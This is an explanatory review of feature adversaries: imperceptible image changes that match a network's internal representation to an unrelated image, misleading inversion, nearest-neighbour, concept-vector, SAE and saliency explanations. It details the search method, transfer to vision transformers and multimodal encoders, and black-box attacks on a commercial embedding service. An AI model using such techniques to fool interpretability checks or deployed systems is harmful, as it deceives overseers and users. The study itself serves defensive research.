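# Adversarial inputs with matched internal features, and how they mislead explanations of neural networks

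## Internal representations and the explanations that depend on them

A neural network that classifies images converts each picture into a series of long lists of numbers before giving its answer. Many methods for explaining the answer start from one of those lists. In 2015, four researchers in Toronto found that they could alter a picture too slightly for a person to notice, yet make one of its lists almost match the corresponding list for an unrelated picture. An explanation that starts from that list then describes the unrelated picture.

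*Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the effect with photographs of a "fancy car" and a dog called Max. The researchers adjusted the pixels of the car photograph until the network's activity for it was "almost identical" to the activity for the photograph of Max. The original and altered car photographs look the same side by side, and nothing of Max is visible in the altered one.

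### Layers, activations and distance

A deep neural network is a chain of functions, its layers. Each layer takes in the output of the layer before it and applies a non-linear transformation. Each unit (or neuron) in the layer computes one number of the result, its activation. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, write a network with $l$ layers as

$$f(x) = f_{l-1}(\dots f_1(f_0(x)))$$

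leaving out the weights. The representation of an input $x$ at layer $k$, or $\varphi_k(x)$, is the full list of activations there.

Caffenet, the classifier in most of Sabour and colleagues' experiments, takes in 154,587 numbers, three colour values for each pixel of a 227 by 227 image. Its second convolutional layer produces 186,624 activations, which is more than the number of input values. Later layers mostly produce fewer, down to 9,216 at the fifth pooling layer and 4,096 at FC7, a layer near the output. The units also respond to different features at different depths. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a progression in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, from edges to textures, then to patterns, then to parts of objects. Explanation methods tend to favour late layers, probably because the units there respond to features closer to things a person would name.

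Two representations at the same layer are two points in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. The usual measure of the distance between them is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. This distance means little by itself because every layer has its own scale. Sabour and colleagues therefore divide the distance after the alteration by the distance before it. The ratio is 1 if the alteration achieved nothing and 0 if the match is perfect. At FC7 they reached 0.12 on average without changing any colour value by more than 10 out of 255.

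In a plain chain such as Caffenet, the layers after layer $k$ depend on the picture only through $\varphi_k$. If the altered car and Max had exactly the same $\varphi_k$, every later layer would produce the same activations for both, and the network would give both the same label. Any explanation computed from $\varphi_k$ alone would also be the same for both. When the match is only close, the argument also requires that small changes in the activations cause only small changes in the explanation. This cannot be assumed for every method, so each one still needs to be tested.

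The better known kind of altered input is the label adversary, which is made only to change the predicted class. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the famous example in which GoogLeNet correctly recognises a panda, then labels the same picture a gibbon with high confidence after a faint change to the pixels. Each class occupies a large region of representation space, and a label adversary may land anywhere in the region of its new class.

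A feature adversary has a much narrower target. Its maker picks a source image to alter (the car) and a guide image to match (Max), then searches for a version of the source whose representation is as close as possible to the guide's. The network usually gives the altered image the guide's label too, although the search doesn't require this.

For either kind, the maker sets a perturbation bound, the largest change that the input may undergo. Often it is a cap $\delta$ on the change to any single colour value:

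$$\|x - s\|_\infty \le \delta$$

where $s$ is the source. With $\delta = 10$ on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 110 to 130. The cap lets every pixel move at once, and it is only a rough stand-in for what people can see. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that better measures of visible difference exist.

### What each kind of explanation uses

Representation inversion reconstructs an image from the activations at one layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and adjust its pixels step by step to minimise

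$$\|\Phi(x) - \Phi_0\|^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

Here $\Phi_0$ is the representation to invert, and $R$ penalises images that do not resemble natural ones. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) instead trained a second network to reconstruct the image, and recovered colours and rough contours even from late layers.

The first term of that formula is the same quantity that the maker of a feature adversary tries to minimize, except that the adversary must also stay near a source image. Mahendran and Vedaldi knew of earlier work by Tatu and colleagues, which showed that added noise could make any two images nearly identical under SIFT, a hand-designed way of describing images. Mahendran and Vedaldi saw no conflict with their own good reconstructions, because such noise hardly ever occurs in natural images. This is reasonable for ordinary photographs,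 but not when someone adds the noise on purpose.

Nearest-neighbour explanations show the user training images that the network processed similarly to the input. The search for these images can use a single layer, but Papernot and McDaniel search every layer and compare the neighbours' labels across layers. An input whose neighbours are cars in the early layers and dogs in the late ones would look suspicious under their scheme.

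A prototype is a stored representation of a training example or of part of one, and in some networks the comparison with prototypes produces the classification itself. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built such a network, ProtoPNet, to recognise bird species. It keeps ten prototypes per species, each the representation of a patch from some training photograph. For a new picture it takes one layer, the last convolutional output, which is a grid of 7 by 7 patches, and finds the patch nearest to each prototype. It converts the distance $d$ into a similarity score,

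$$\log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

with $\epsilon$ a small constant, and a weighted sum of the scores decides the species. In one example a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The user sees the matching patches side by side.

A concept vector is a direction in one layer's activations that represents something a person can name, such as stripes. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) find the vector for stripes by training a linear classifier to separate photographs of striped things from random photographs, using their activations at a chosen layer. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They then test whether the network's score for "zebra" rises as the activations move along that vector, and report the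 fraction of zebra photographs for which it does. The calculation also involves the later layers, but it depends on each photograph only through its activations at the chosen layer.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no list of concepts in advance, and researchers have applied them widely to language models. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the activation vector $h$ of one layer as a much longer vector $z$ with only a few active entries, and then rebuilds $h$ from $z$. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form:

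$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = g(W_d z + b_d)$$

A person or another model then labels each entry of $z$ after looking at the inputs that activate it most. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and finds that differences in design and evaluation make it hard to say how well the method works.

Saliency maps mark the pixels that mattered most to the output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented a version for a single image and a single class. In the simplest form, the value at each pixel is the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. By the chain rule this derivative is a product of two parts, one for the layers above $k$ and one for the layers below:

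$$\nabla_x h(x) = J_k(x)^{\top}\, \nabla h(\varphi_k(x))$$

where $h$ is now the class score and $J_k(x)$ records how the activations at layer $k$ respond to each pixel. A feature adversary can bring $\varphi_k(x)$ close to the guide's, but $J_k(x)$ still depends on the car's own pixels. So a match at one layer does not by itself force the saliency maps to match.

*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, describes feature visualisation as a way to find out what a network, or part of one, responds to. The method does not explain a decision about any particular picture. It searches over pixels to synthesise an image that strongly activates one unit in one layer, and the user takes that image as a description of the unit. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) compare it with a simpler method, collecting the dataset images that activate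 a unit most. They also warn that some units respond to several unrelated things. With either method, once a unit has the description "dog's snout", anyone who finds it active on a new picture will suppose that the picture has a snout in it.

### Faithful to the model, accurate about the input

An explanation is faithful to the model if it correctly describes what the model computed, whether or not the model was right. It is accurate about the input if it correctly describes what the input contains, as a person would judge it. The altered car shows how an explanation can have one of these properties without the other.

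Suppose someone inverts the altered car photograph's representation at the matched layer and gets a blurry dog. This reconstruction is faithful to the network, because the activations at that layer resemble those for a dog and the network's label follows from them. However, it is inaccurate about the photograph, which shows a car.

Suppose that a caption generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, takes the same photograph and lists wheels, a windscreen and shiny bodywork as the reasons for the label. The list describes the picture correctly but is false as an account of the decision, because the network arrived at the label "dog" through activations that match a dog's. The fault would be harder to notice with the unaltered car. If the network had recognised that car by the road underneath it, the same list would fit both the photograph and the label and still be unfaithful. *Benchmarking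 Faithfulness* (2023) concludes more generally that an objectively correct explanation need not be faithful if the model reached the same answer by another line of reasoning.

The blurry dog reflects only the layer it was reconstructed from, though. When Sabour and colleagues inverted earlier layers of altered images, the reconstructions looked more like the source image. Saying that the network represented a dog is therefore accurate for a late layer but too broad for the whole network.

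Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people, which is separate from its faithfulness. For example, an explanation that shows a blurry dog next to the label "dog" convinces anyone who has not seen the photograph. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting explanations, since someone who already understood the model would not need an explanation.

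A similar-sounding distinction comes from work on Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features of the input. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare credit risk modelling with biological discovery and argue that whether an explanation should be true to the model or to the data depends on the application. Being true to the data here means respecting the correlations between features across a dataset, which is different from being right about the content of one picture.

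Faithfulness is harder to test than to define. Under one common test, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. The altered car does not fail this test, because its label changed along with its explanation. A saliency map that changes while the label stays the same does fail, but that result may be wrong, because the network's internal activity may have changed considerably without changing the label. Baniecki and Biecek (2023) report in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* that Ghorbani and colleagues, who made the first attack of this kind, traced the weakness to the network itself.

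Settling such a case requires measuring both the activations and the explanation. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) did this for SAEs in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. In most of their scenarios, tiny changes to a text altered the concepts that the SAE identified while the language model's own activations hardly changed, so the explanation no longer matched the model. With the altered car, the activations changed a lot, so the explanation should change with them.

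Jacovi and Goldberg would prefer to grade faithfulness by degree rather than give a yes-or-no verdict. They reason that every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. The available tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

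### What an attacker may be able to change

Attackers most often change the input. In the standard attack of this type, as Baniecki and Biecek define it, the explanation changes and the prediction stays about the same. A feature adversary changes both, so the label and the explanation agree with each other but not with the photograph. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) credits Zhang and colleagues with the reverse of the standard attack, which changes the prediction but keeps the original explanation, making the tampering harder to detect.

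These attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. The basic search for a feature adversary is a white-box attack because it follows gradients from a hidden layer back to the pixels.

An attacker can also change an explanation without altering the input or the network, by adding pictures to the example data the explanation relies on. Nearest neighbours come from a stored training set, and a concept vector comes from photographs the analyst collected. Kim and colleagues point out that even a random set of photographs yields a concept vector, so they refit the vector, typically 500 times, against different random photographs and discard concepts whose scores are inconsistent. This removes meaningless concepts, but it might not catch a coherent set of photographs chosen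 to mislead.

An attacker with access to the model can adjust its weights so that the explanations change for every input while the predictions stay nearly the same. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) notes that attacks on the weights carry over to all the explanation methods considered, though it treats altered inputs as the more realistic threat. A backdoor attack combines a changed model with an altered input. The attacker tampers with the training data so that a chosen pattern in a later input triggers the false explanation. Feature visualisation synthesises an image for a unit without using a picture from the user, so a change to the weights can affect that image but the altered car photograph cannot.

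## The 2015 experiments that matched one image's features to another's

Sabour and colleagues first posted the work behind the altered car photograph on 16 November 2015, and the International Conference on Learning Representations published it in 2016. Most of the paper reports which labels the altered images received, how close their representations came to the guides', and whether those representations resembled those of ordinary photographs.

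### The search for a matching image

The maker chooses a source image $s$, a guide image $g$, a layer $k$ and a perturbation bound $\delta$. The altered image $\hat{x}$ is then the solution of

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; \|\varphi_k(x) - \varphi_k(g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - s\|_\infty \le \delta$$

Here $x$ is any candidate image of the right size, and "arg min" picks the candidate that makes the expression after it smallest. That expression is the squared Euclidean distance between the candidate's representation and the guide's, which is fixed. The constraint applies separately to each of the 154,587 colour values in Caffenet's input image.

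The guide's pixels enter the problem only through $\varphi_k(g)$, so nothing pushes the altered image to look like the guide. The guide's class doesn't enter at all, so, as Wiyatno and colleagues point out, the person making the altered image has to supply a guide image and a layer but no target label.

To improve a candidate, the search needs the derivative of the squared distance with respect to every colour value. The chain rule gives all of these at once:

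$$\nabla_x \|\varphi_k(x) - \varphi_k(g)\|_2^2 = 2\, J_k(x)^{\top}\big(\varphi_k(x) - \varphi_k(g)\big)$$

$J_k(x)$ is the matrix from the saliency formula, which describes how the activations at layer $k$ respond to each pixel. A positive entry in the result means raising that colour value slightly would increase the distance, so the search lowers it.

Following the gradient alone can be slow, because it gives the slope at the current point but not how the slope is about to change. A full table of second derivatives would supply that information, but for Caffenet's inputs it would have about 24 billion entries. Sabour and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, a solver that estimates the curvature from its last few steps and stores only a handful of vectors. Zhu, Byrd and colleagues (2011), in *L-BFGS-B*, describe the program as suited to problems whose only constraints have the form $l \le x \le u$.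 The perturbation bound has this form, with $l = s - \delta$ and $u = s + \delta$. A colour value that reaches its limit stops there while the others keep changing. Since the network is non-linear, the solver may stop at a good match that is not the best one.

Sabour and colleagues found that a fixed $\delta$ of 10 out of 255 worked for most images across several networks and layers, with negligible visible distortion. Only layers near the input needed more. In their example pictures they used 5 for FC7, 10 for the fifth pooling layer (P5) and 15 for the third convolutional layer (C3). A larger bound makes the distortion easier to see, but it looks like noise. Among natural photographs, they found no altered image in which a viewer could make out the guide, and the difference between the altered image and the source had little visible structure.

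Rozsa and colleagues introduced a closely related search in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016). Their method, LOTS, starts from an "origin" image and takes small gradient steps until the image's representation is within a set distance of a target, or until the network gives the desired class. The target can be any list of activations, including one that no image produced. *FAME* (2026), which presents a method for explaining image classifiers and face recognition systems, uses LOTS and describes how it can attack face recognition. The attacker alters one face photograph until its representation approaches that of a chosen person in the system's gallery.

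### The labels that the altered images received

In their first test, Sabour and colleagues took 100 random source and guide pairs from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and matched each pair at FC7 with $\delta = 10$. Caffenet gave the altered image the guide's class in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's class. The pattern was the same whether or not the network had seen the source photograph in training.

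They repeated the test on three other networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG CNN-S) and on two more copies of AlexNet, one trained on 205 classes of scene and the other on those classes plus 977 from ImageNet. These networks assigned the altered image to the guide's class in 97% to 100% of cases, and again never to the source's class.

The near match at FC7 makes these figures less striking. Only one layer, FC8, lies between FC7 and Caffenet's class scores, so images with nearly the same FC7 features should get similar scores. The label test therefore mainly confirms that the remaining distance at FC7 is too small to affect the classification.

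In a separate test, Sabour and colleagues gave the images made for one network to the other networks, which misclassified 54% of them on average, though usually not as the guide's class. They do not report how often the other networks misclassified the unaltered photographs. Some of these would presumably have been misclassified anyway, so the share of errors due to the alteration is uncertain. Label adversaries were already known to transfer partially between networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, altered handwritten digits to fool one small network at a time and found that other networks misclassified between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair of networks.

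The disagreement about the label is more informative than the 54%, because it suggests that the altered picture's features resemble the guide's only in the network used to make it, and that in another network they are those of an ordinary damaged photograph. Later attacks tried to make other networks assign the guide's class as well. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) credits the Activation Attack, from 2019, as the first such targeted attack to match a target image's features. The Activation Attack minimises the Euclidean distance between features at a single layer of a network the attacker can inspect, in the hope of fooling one the attacker cannot. Attacks from 2020 used several layers and replaced the single target image with a model of how a whole class's features vary.

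### How close the representations came

For their main measurements at FC7, Sabour and colleagues used more than 20,000 pairs, all drawn from just 20 source photographs and guides covering all 1,000 classes. They chose fifteen of the sources at random from ImageNet's training, validation and test images, and picked the other five by hand from Wikipedia and the validation images to add variety. The evidence therefore covers many guides but few sources, and 20,000 overstates the number of independent trials. Tests on 100 random pairs give some further support to the paper's conclusion that one can "confound almost any image with any other chosen image".

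The basic measure is again the distance ratio, $d(\hat{x}, g)/d(s, g)$, where $d(a,b)$ is the distance between the representations of images $a$ and $b$. If the ratio is below 0.5, the representation of the altered image $\hat{x}$ must be closer to that of the guide $g$ than to that of the source $s$, because the triangle inequality gives $d(\hat{x}, s) \ge d(s,g) - d(\hat{x},g) > d(\hat{x},g)$. The averages for Caffenet were as follows, where Conv2 is the second convolutional layer.

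| Bound $\delta$ (out of 255) | Ratio at FC7 | Ratio at Conv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

At FC7, even the tightest bound, $\delta = 5$, let the search move the features most of the way to the other image's. Complete failures were rare, with the ratio staying above 0.8 in only 0.1% of pairs. At Conv2, the search needed $\delta = 25$ to get just over halfway. An explanation built on an early layer is therefore harder for this method to attack than one built on a late layer, at least in this network.

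Two unrelated photographs may be so far apart that 12% of the distance between them is still large, so Sabour and colleagues compared the remaining gap with distances between ordinary photographs. The altered image was often the guide's nearest neighbour at FC7. The gap between the two was also much smaller than the usual gap between a training image of the guide's class and its nearest neighbour. At $\delta = 10$, only 8% of the altered images were still at least as close to their source as two photographs of the source's class are to each other on average.

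The researchers compared nearest neighbours as a check that does not depend on the scale of the distances. For each altered image and its guide, they listed the three training images with the closest representations, excluding the guide from the altered image's list, and counted how many images the two lists shared. They used 100 pairs per network, with $\delta = 10$ and at most 500 solver steps.

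| Network | All three neighbours shared | At least two shared |
|---|---|---|
| Caffenet | 71% | 95% |
| AlexNet | 72% | 97% |
| GoogLeNet | 87% | 100% |
| VGG CNN-S | 84% | 100% |
| AlexNet trained on scenes | 91% | 100% |
| AlexNet trained on scenes and objects | 85% | 100% |

The layer was FC7 except in GoogLeNet, where it was the final pooling layer. In Caffenet, there was about a 71% chance that the three training images most similar to the altered car, by this measure, were exactly the three most similar to Max.

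The researchers also checked whether the altered image sat in as crowded a part of the space as the guide did. They averaged the altered image's distance to its three nearest neighbours and ranked that average against the averages for all the training images of the class. They then did the same for the guide. The median difference in rank was about 6 percentile points for Caffenet and 2 for GoogLeNet, but the differences varied widely, reaching 65 points in the worst Caffenet case.

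### Whether the matched representation looks natural

An altered image's representation can be close to the guide's and still be unlike that of a real photograph. The representations of a class's photographs probably occupy only a thin, curved surface within the 4,096 dimensions of FC7. An altered image's representation might lie just off that surface, in which case a detector could catch it. Sabour and colleagues ran two tests for this at FC7 and P5, with the same 20 sources and with guides from 30 random classes.

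One test fits a small statistical model to the points around the guide. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which a cloud of points varies most. Tipping and Bishop, in *Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis*, derive those directions from a probability model, so the fitted model can also give a likelihood for any new point. A point that lies outside the cloud in an unusual direction gets a low likelihood even if it is not far away.

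Sabour and colleagues took the guide's 20 nearest neighbours, chose 15 of them at random and fitted the model to those. They moved the model's centre onto the guide and scored each point $z$ by

$$\Delta L(z, g) = L(z) - L(g)$$

where $L$ is the log likelihood. The score cannot be above zero, because the guide is at the peak. They compared the altered image's score with those of the five neighbours they had left out, and with those of ten more distant ones, the 41st to the 50th nearest. The altered images fitted the local model well. The results also looked much the same for guides from the training set and guides from the validation set, which the network had never seen. The researchers concluded that the effect is a property of the representation, rather than a symptom of poor generalisation from the training images.

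The other test avoids the assumption that the surroundings are roughly flat. It uses the same 15 reference neighbours, with representations $r_1, \dots, r_{15}$, to check whether the altered image lies in the same direction from them as the guide does. In the formula below, $z$ and $g$ are also representations.

$$\Omega(z, g) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15} \frac{\langle r_i - z,\; r_i - g\rangle}{\|r_i - z\|\,\|r_i - g\|}$$

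Each term is the cosine of the angle at one reference point between the line to $z$ and the line to $g$. If $z$ and $g$ lie in the same direction from every reference point, the average is 1. Sabour and colleagues call this angular consistency. Its results were very similar in shape to those from the likelihood test.

Both scores depend on closeness to the guide, and the search had already made the altered image close. Suppose a reference neighbour lies at distance 1 from the guide and the altered image at distance 0.3. The angle between the lines from the neighbour to the guide and to the altered image can then be at most about 17 degrees, so its cosine cannot fall below 0.95, whatever direction the altered image lies in from the guide. A high score for angular consistency therefore partly restates the small distance ratio. The likelihood test is more sensitive to direction, but it also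 favours points that are closer to the guide than the natural neighbours are. Together, the tests support the claim that altered images are not obvious outliers near their guides. They give weaker support to the idea that altered images lie on the same sheet as real photographs.

In the paper's supplement, Sabour and colleagues also made feature adversaries with the fast gradient method, which moves every colour value by the full $\delta$ in a single step. The local model around the guide fitted these images less well than those from the full L-BFGS-B search, so a cruder attack may leave traces that the full search does not.

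### Reconstructing pictures from the altered images

The paper uses only one interpretability tool, Mahendran and Vedaldi's method for inverting representations. Sabour and colleagues took one source image and one guide image and made three altered images, each matched to the guide at a different layer (C3, P5 or FC7). They then inverted the representations of all five images at each of the three layers. The supplement repeats this for five more pairs.

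The result depended on the inverted layer's position relative to the matched one. For an image matched at FC7, the reconstruction from C3 looked more like the source, and the one from FC7 looked like the guide. For an image matched at C3, the reconstruction from C3 was a mixture of the two images, and those from higher layers looked more like the guide. In almost all cases, the resemblance to the guide began at the matched layer. Wiyatno and colleagues write that the inverted images resembled the target, but this summary omits the results from lower layers.

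This pattern makes sense given how the search works. The layers below the matched one receive an image nearly identical to the source, and the search does not force their activations to match the guide's, while the layers above depend only on the matched activations.

Someone who uses inversion as an explanation and inverts only FC7 sees the dog, with no warning that anything is wrong. Someone who also inverts C3 might notice the conflict, although Sabour and colleagues did not test this. They used inversion to study the altered images and treated its output as an accurate representation of what the network had encoded. They judged the reconstructions by eye and did not measure resemblance. The reconstructions also do not show how a concept vector or a saliency map would behave on the same image.

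Mahendran and Vedaldi stress that many different images may share nearly the same representation, and that their inversion method finds some of them. The penalty $R$ for unnatural images determines which ones. They set the main part of this penalty, which favours smooth pictures, a hundred times higher at the late layers than at the earliest ones, and they chose the settings partly by eye because they wanted pictures that made visual sense. When they reduced that part a hundredfold at FC7 (after its non-linear step), the average error of the match fell from 15.5% to 10.5%, but the resulting images barely resembled anything natural.

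The altered car is one of these solutions. Its representation at FC7 is close to Max's, so it is a legitimate inversion of Max's representation, even though it looks like a car. It matches about as well as the tool's own pictures do. Sabour and colleagues' altered images missed their targets by 12% of the distance between source and guide on average, and Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions missed theirs by 15.5% of the average distance between photographs. The comparison is rough because the two percentages use slightly different baselines.

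The inversion tool produces a blurry dog from the altered car's activations because it never uses the car's pixels and favours smooth, plausible pictures. The result correctly indicates that a dog-like picture would produce nearly the same activations as the altered car, but it would be wrong to infer that the input looked like a dog.

### How feature adversaries differ from label adversaries

Sabour and colleagues adapted their search from the one that Szegedy and colleagues had used to make label adversaries. For an image $x$, a change $r$ and a wrong label $\ell$, the earlier problem was

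$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = \ell, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

where $f$ gives the network's label and $m$ is the number of input values. The label is a condition that the solution has to meet, and the search makes the change as small as it can. Its last condition merely keeps the colours within their valid range. Because the exact problem is hard, Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised $c\|r\|$ plus the network's classification loss for the label $\ell$, and tuned the constant $c$ to keep the change small. In one set of pictures they made AlexNet label every altered image an ostrich.

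The search for a feature adversary reverses these roles. It keeps the change to the image within a set limit and uses as much of that limit as it needs to bring the image's internal features closer to those of the guide image.

To compare the results inside the network, Sabour and colleagues counted the units that were active (with activation above zero) for both the source and the altered image, and divided by the number active for at least one of them. If each image activates 100 units, an overlap of 12% means that they share about 21 of them, and an overlap of 39% means about 56.

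| Caffenet layer | Overlap with source, feature adversaries | Overlap with source, label adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional (C1) | 78% | 94% |
| Third convolutional (C3) | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth convolutional (C5) | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

In the convolutional layers, the proportion of active units changed by at most two percentage points, so the alteration must have switched off roughly as many units as it switched on. By C5, feature adversaries had moved the set of active units two-thirds of the way towards a completely different set. Label adversaries changed the network's answer while keeping most of the source's active units until late in the network.

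The two methods stop at different points, which probably accounts for some of the gap. The search for a label adversary ends once the image is just over the boundary of the new class. If the search continued, with the same allowance as for a feature adversary, the resulting image might share fewer units with its source. The comparison still describes the two kinds of image as people ordinarily make them.

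The neighbourhood tests also separated feature adversaries from label adversaries. Feature adversaries were close to their nearest neighbour in the new class and lay in similarly crowded regions. Label adversaries were not close to their nearest neighbour, and a local probability model centred on it fitted them badly. An explanation method that retrieves similar training images could therefore find a convincing match for a feature adversary. For a label adversary, the nearest example may be a poor match, and a user who could see the distance might become suspicious.

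### Where the search failed

The method did not always work on low-resolution images or hand-drawn characters. Sabour and colleagues tested it on LeNet, a small network, using handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and small colour photographs from CIFAR10. It worked on some images, but for others they had to loosen the perturbation bound until traces of the guide were visible. An MNIST digit has only 784 pixels, so the search has far fewer values to adjust than in a photograph for Caffenet, and noise is easy to spot on a plain background. These differences may explain the failures, but the researchers did not settle on a cause.

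The search also failed in many cases on a version of Caffenet that had been trained on ImageNet and then on the narrower task of recognising a photograph's style rather than its contents, using the Flickr Style dataset. Sabour and colleagues could still easily match the class scores at FC8, but at FC7 the search often stopped without getting close to the guide. They suggest that the further training had distorted FC7 in favour of style, so that the layer no longer gave a good general description of an image and Euclidean distance there was no longer a useful target.

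The researchers suggested that the network's depth, the size of the image region each unit responds to, and the type of picture might also affect whether the search succeeds, but they left these factors to later work. Their tests of the cause, on a linear approximation of Caffenet and on copies with random weights, used ordinary photographs. The failures also came from one solver with one measure of distance, so a stronger search might still find a match at FC7 in the style network.

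## Repeating the result on vision transformers and multimodal encoders

Sabour and colleagues attacked only convolutional networks. Their layers slide small filters across the picture, so a unit near the input responds only to a small neighbourhood of pixels. Many newer systems use a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and combines information across patches throughout the network. Developers also tend to reuse one large encoder for many purposes. An encoder's final output is a representation, called an embedding, instead of a label. If feature adversaries depended on convolution, or on training for a fixed list of labels, these newer encoders should resist them.

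### Matching embeddings in ImageBind and CLIP

Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, ran the search on ImageBind, whose image encoder comes from CLIP. CLIP's developers trained it on pictures with captions, so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. ImageBind extends the same space to sound and other kinds of input. Its image encoder takes 150,528 colour values and returns an embedding of 1,024 numbers. The researchers kept the 2015 objective, applied it to the encoder's output and set no perturbation bound. They started at the source image and took small gradient steps, and the embeddings matched before the change to the image became noticeable. Reaching a match took about 25,000 steps at their smallest step size and 3,000 at their largest.

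ImageBind then classified altered photographs of cats as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. The researchers also matched images of a church, golf carts and a cauliflower to one photograph of a boy with a fish, and ImageBind gave them all that photograph's label. The same procedure worked on three smaller CLIP encoders and on five other transformers: BEiT, Swin, DeiT, ViTMAE and ViTMSN.

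To see why such small changes were enough, Salman and colleagues measured how fast the embedding moves as the picture moves in a given direction. For an encoder $f$, a picture $x$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, the sensitivity is the smallest $L_v$ for which

$$\|f(x + \beta v) - f(x + \alpha v)\| \le L_v\,|\beta - \alpha|$$

holds for all small $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Along the direction that the search followed, the sensitivity was two orders of magnitude higher than along random directions. It was four orders of magnitude higher than along directions chosen to leave the embedding unchanged. Random noise of the same size would therefore move the embedding only about a hundredth as far. Part of this gap is simple geometry, since a random direction consists mostly of changes that the embedding ignores. With these input and output sizes, that accounts for a factor of about 12. The rest suggests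 that the search favours the few directions to which the encoder is most sensitive.

Salman and colleagues argue mainly from examples. They say that the procedure worked on every image they tried and that they picked their examples at random, but they give neither the number of pairs nor a success rate. They also report nothing comparable to the average distance ratio of 0.12 from 2015. Their results establish that feature adversaries exist for transformers, but do not show how often the search would fail under a fixed bound.

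Later that year, *Unaligning Everything* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) replaced the guide image with text and did report a success rate, which was 100% for ImageNet photographs matched to 992 short toxic comments. A match counted as a success if ImageBind then classified the picture as that comment, which only requires the comment to fit better than the alternatives. The largest change to any colour value averaged 0.09 for one-token comments and 0.03 for three-token ones, or about 23 and 8 out of 255 if colour values run from 0 to 1.

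### Matching pictures to words and sounds

In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2024), Zhang, Jha and colleagues limited the size of the attack's perturbations and tested the attack on several tasks. An "adversarial illusion" is an altered picture or recording whose embedding is close to that of an unrelated input of another kind, such as a sentence. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

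In ImageBind, an ordinary photograph and its own label had an average similarity of 0.29. With a bound of 16 out of 255, altered photographs reached a similarity of 0.96 with a randomly chosen wrong label, and all 100 received that label. With a bound of 1 out of 255, 93% still did. Results for altered sounds were similar.

A similarity of 0.96 is far higher than any normal photograph would have with a piece of text. By the triangle inequality for angles, the embedding of such an image must lie at least 56 degrees from that of a photograph with the usual similarity of 0.29 to the same text. An image matched to text may therefore have a very unnatural embedding, and a tool that retrieves similar photographs might find nothing close to it. An attacker who wants a convincing neighbour would do better to match the image to a guide photograph, as Sabour and colleagues did.

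Zhang and colleagues then tried the attack on encoders whose weights it did not use. They used OpenCLIP, an open family of CLIP encoders, to alter images within a bound of 16 out of 255, and tested those images on ImageBind and AudioCLIP.

| Encoder used to alter the image | Success on ImageBind | Success on AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, transformer version | 100% | 1% |
| OpenCLIP, convolutional version | 0% | 88% |
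| Both together | 100% | 90% |

The two target encoders are closely related to the encoders used for the attack. ImageBind builds on a transformer CLIP, and AudioCLIP on a convolutional one. The AudioCLIP figures come from a partly trained version that remains compatible with CLIP, and the images did not transfer to the fully trained version. The table is therefore good evidence about encoders that share a common origin, but little evidence about unrelated ones.

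The test on Titan, Amazon's commercial embedding service, is closer to a real attack because the researchers could only submit images and read the returned embeddings. They started with images altered using OpenCLIP and improved them by trial and error. Only 3% of the starting images worked immediately. With the same bound and a limit of 100,000 queries per image, the researchers succeeded on 42% of 50 images, after about 18,000 queries on average. The rate was 30% when they didn't start from the OpenCLIP images.

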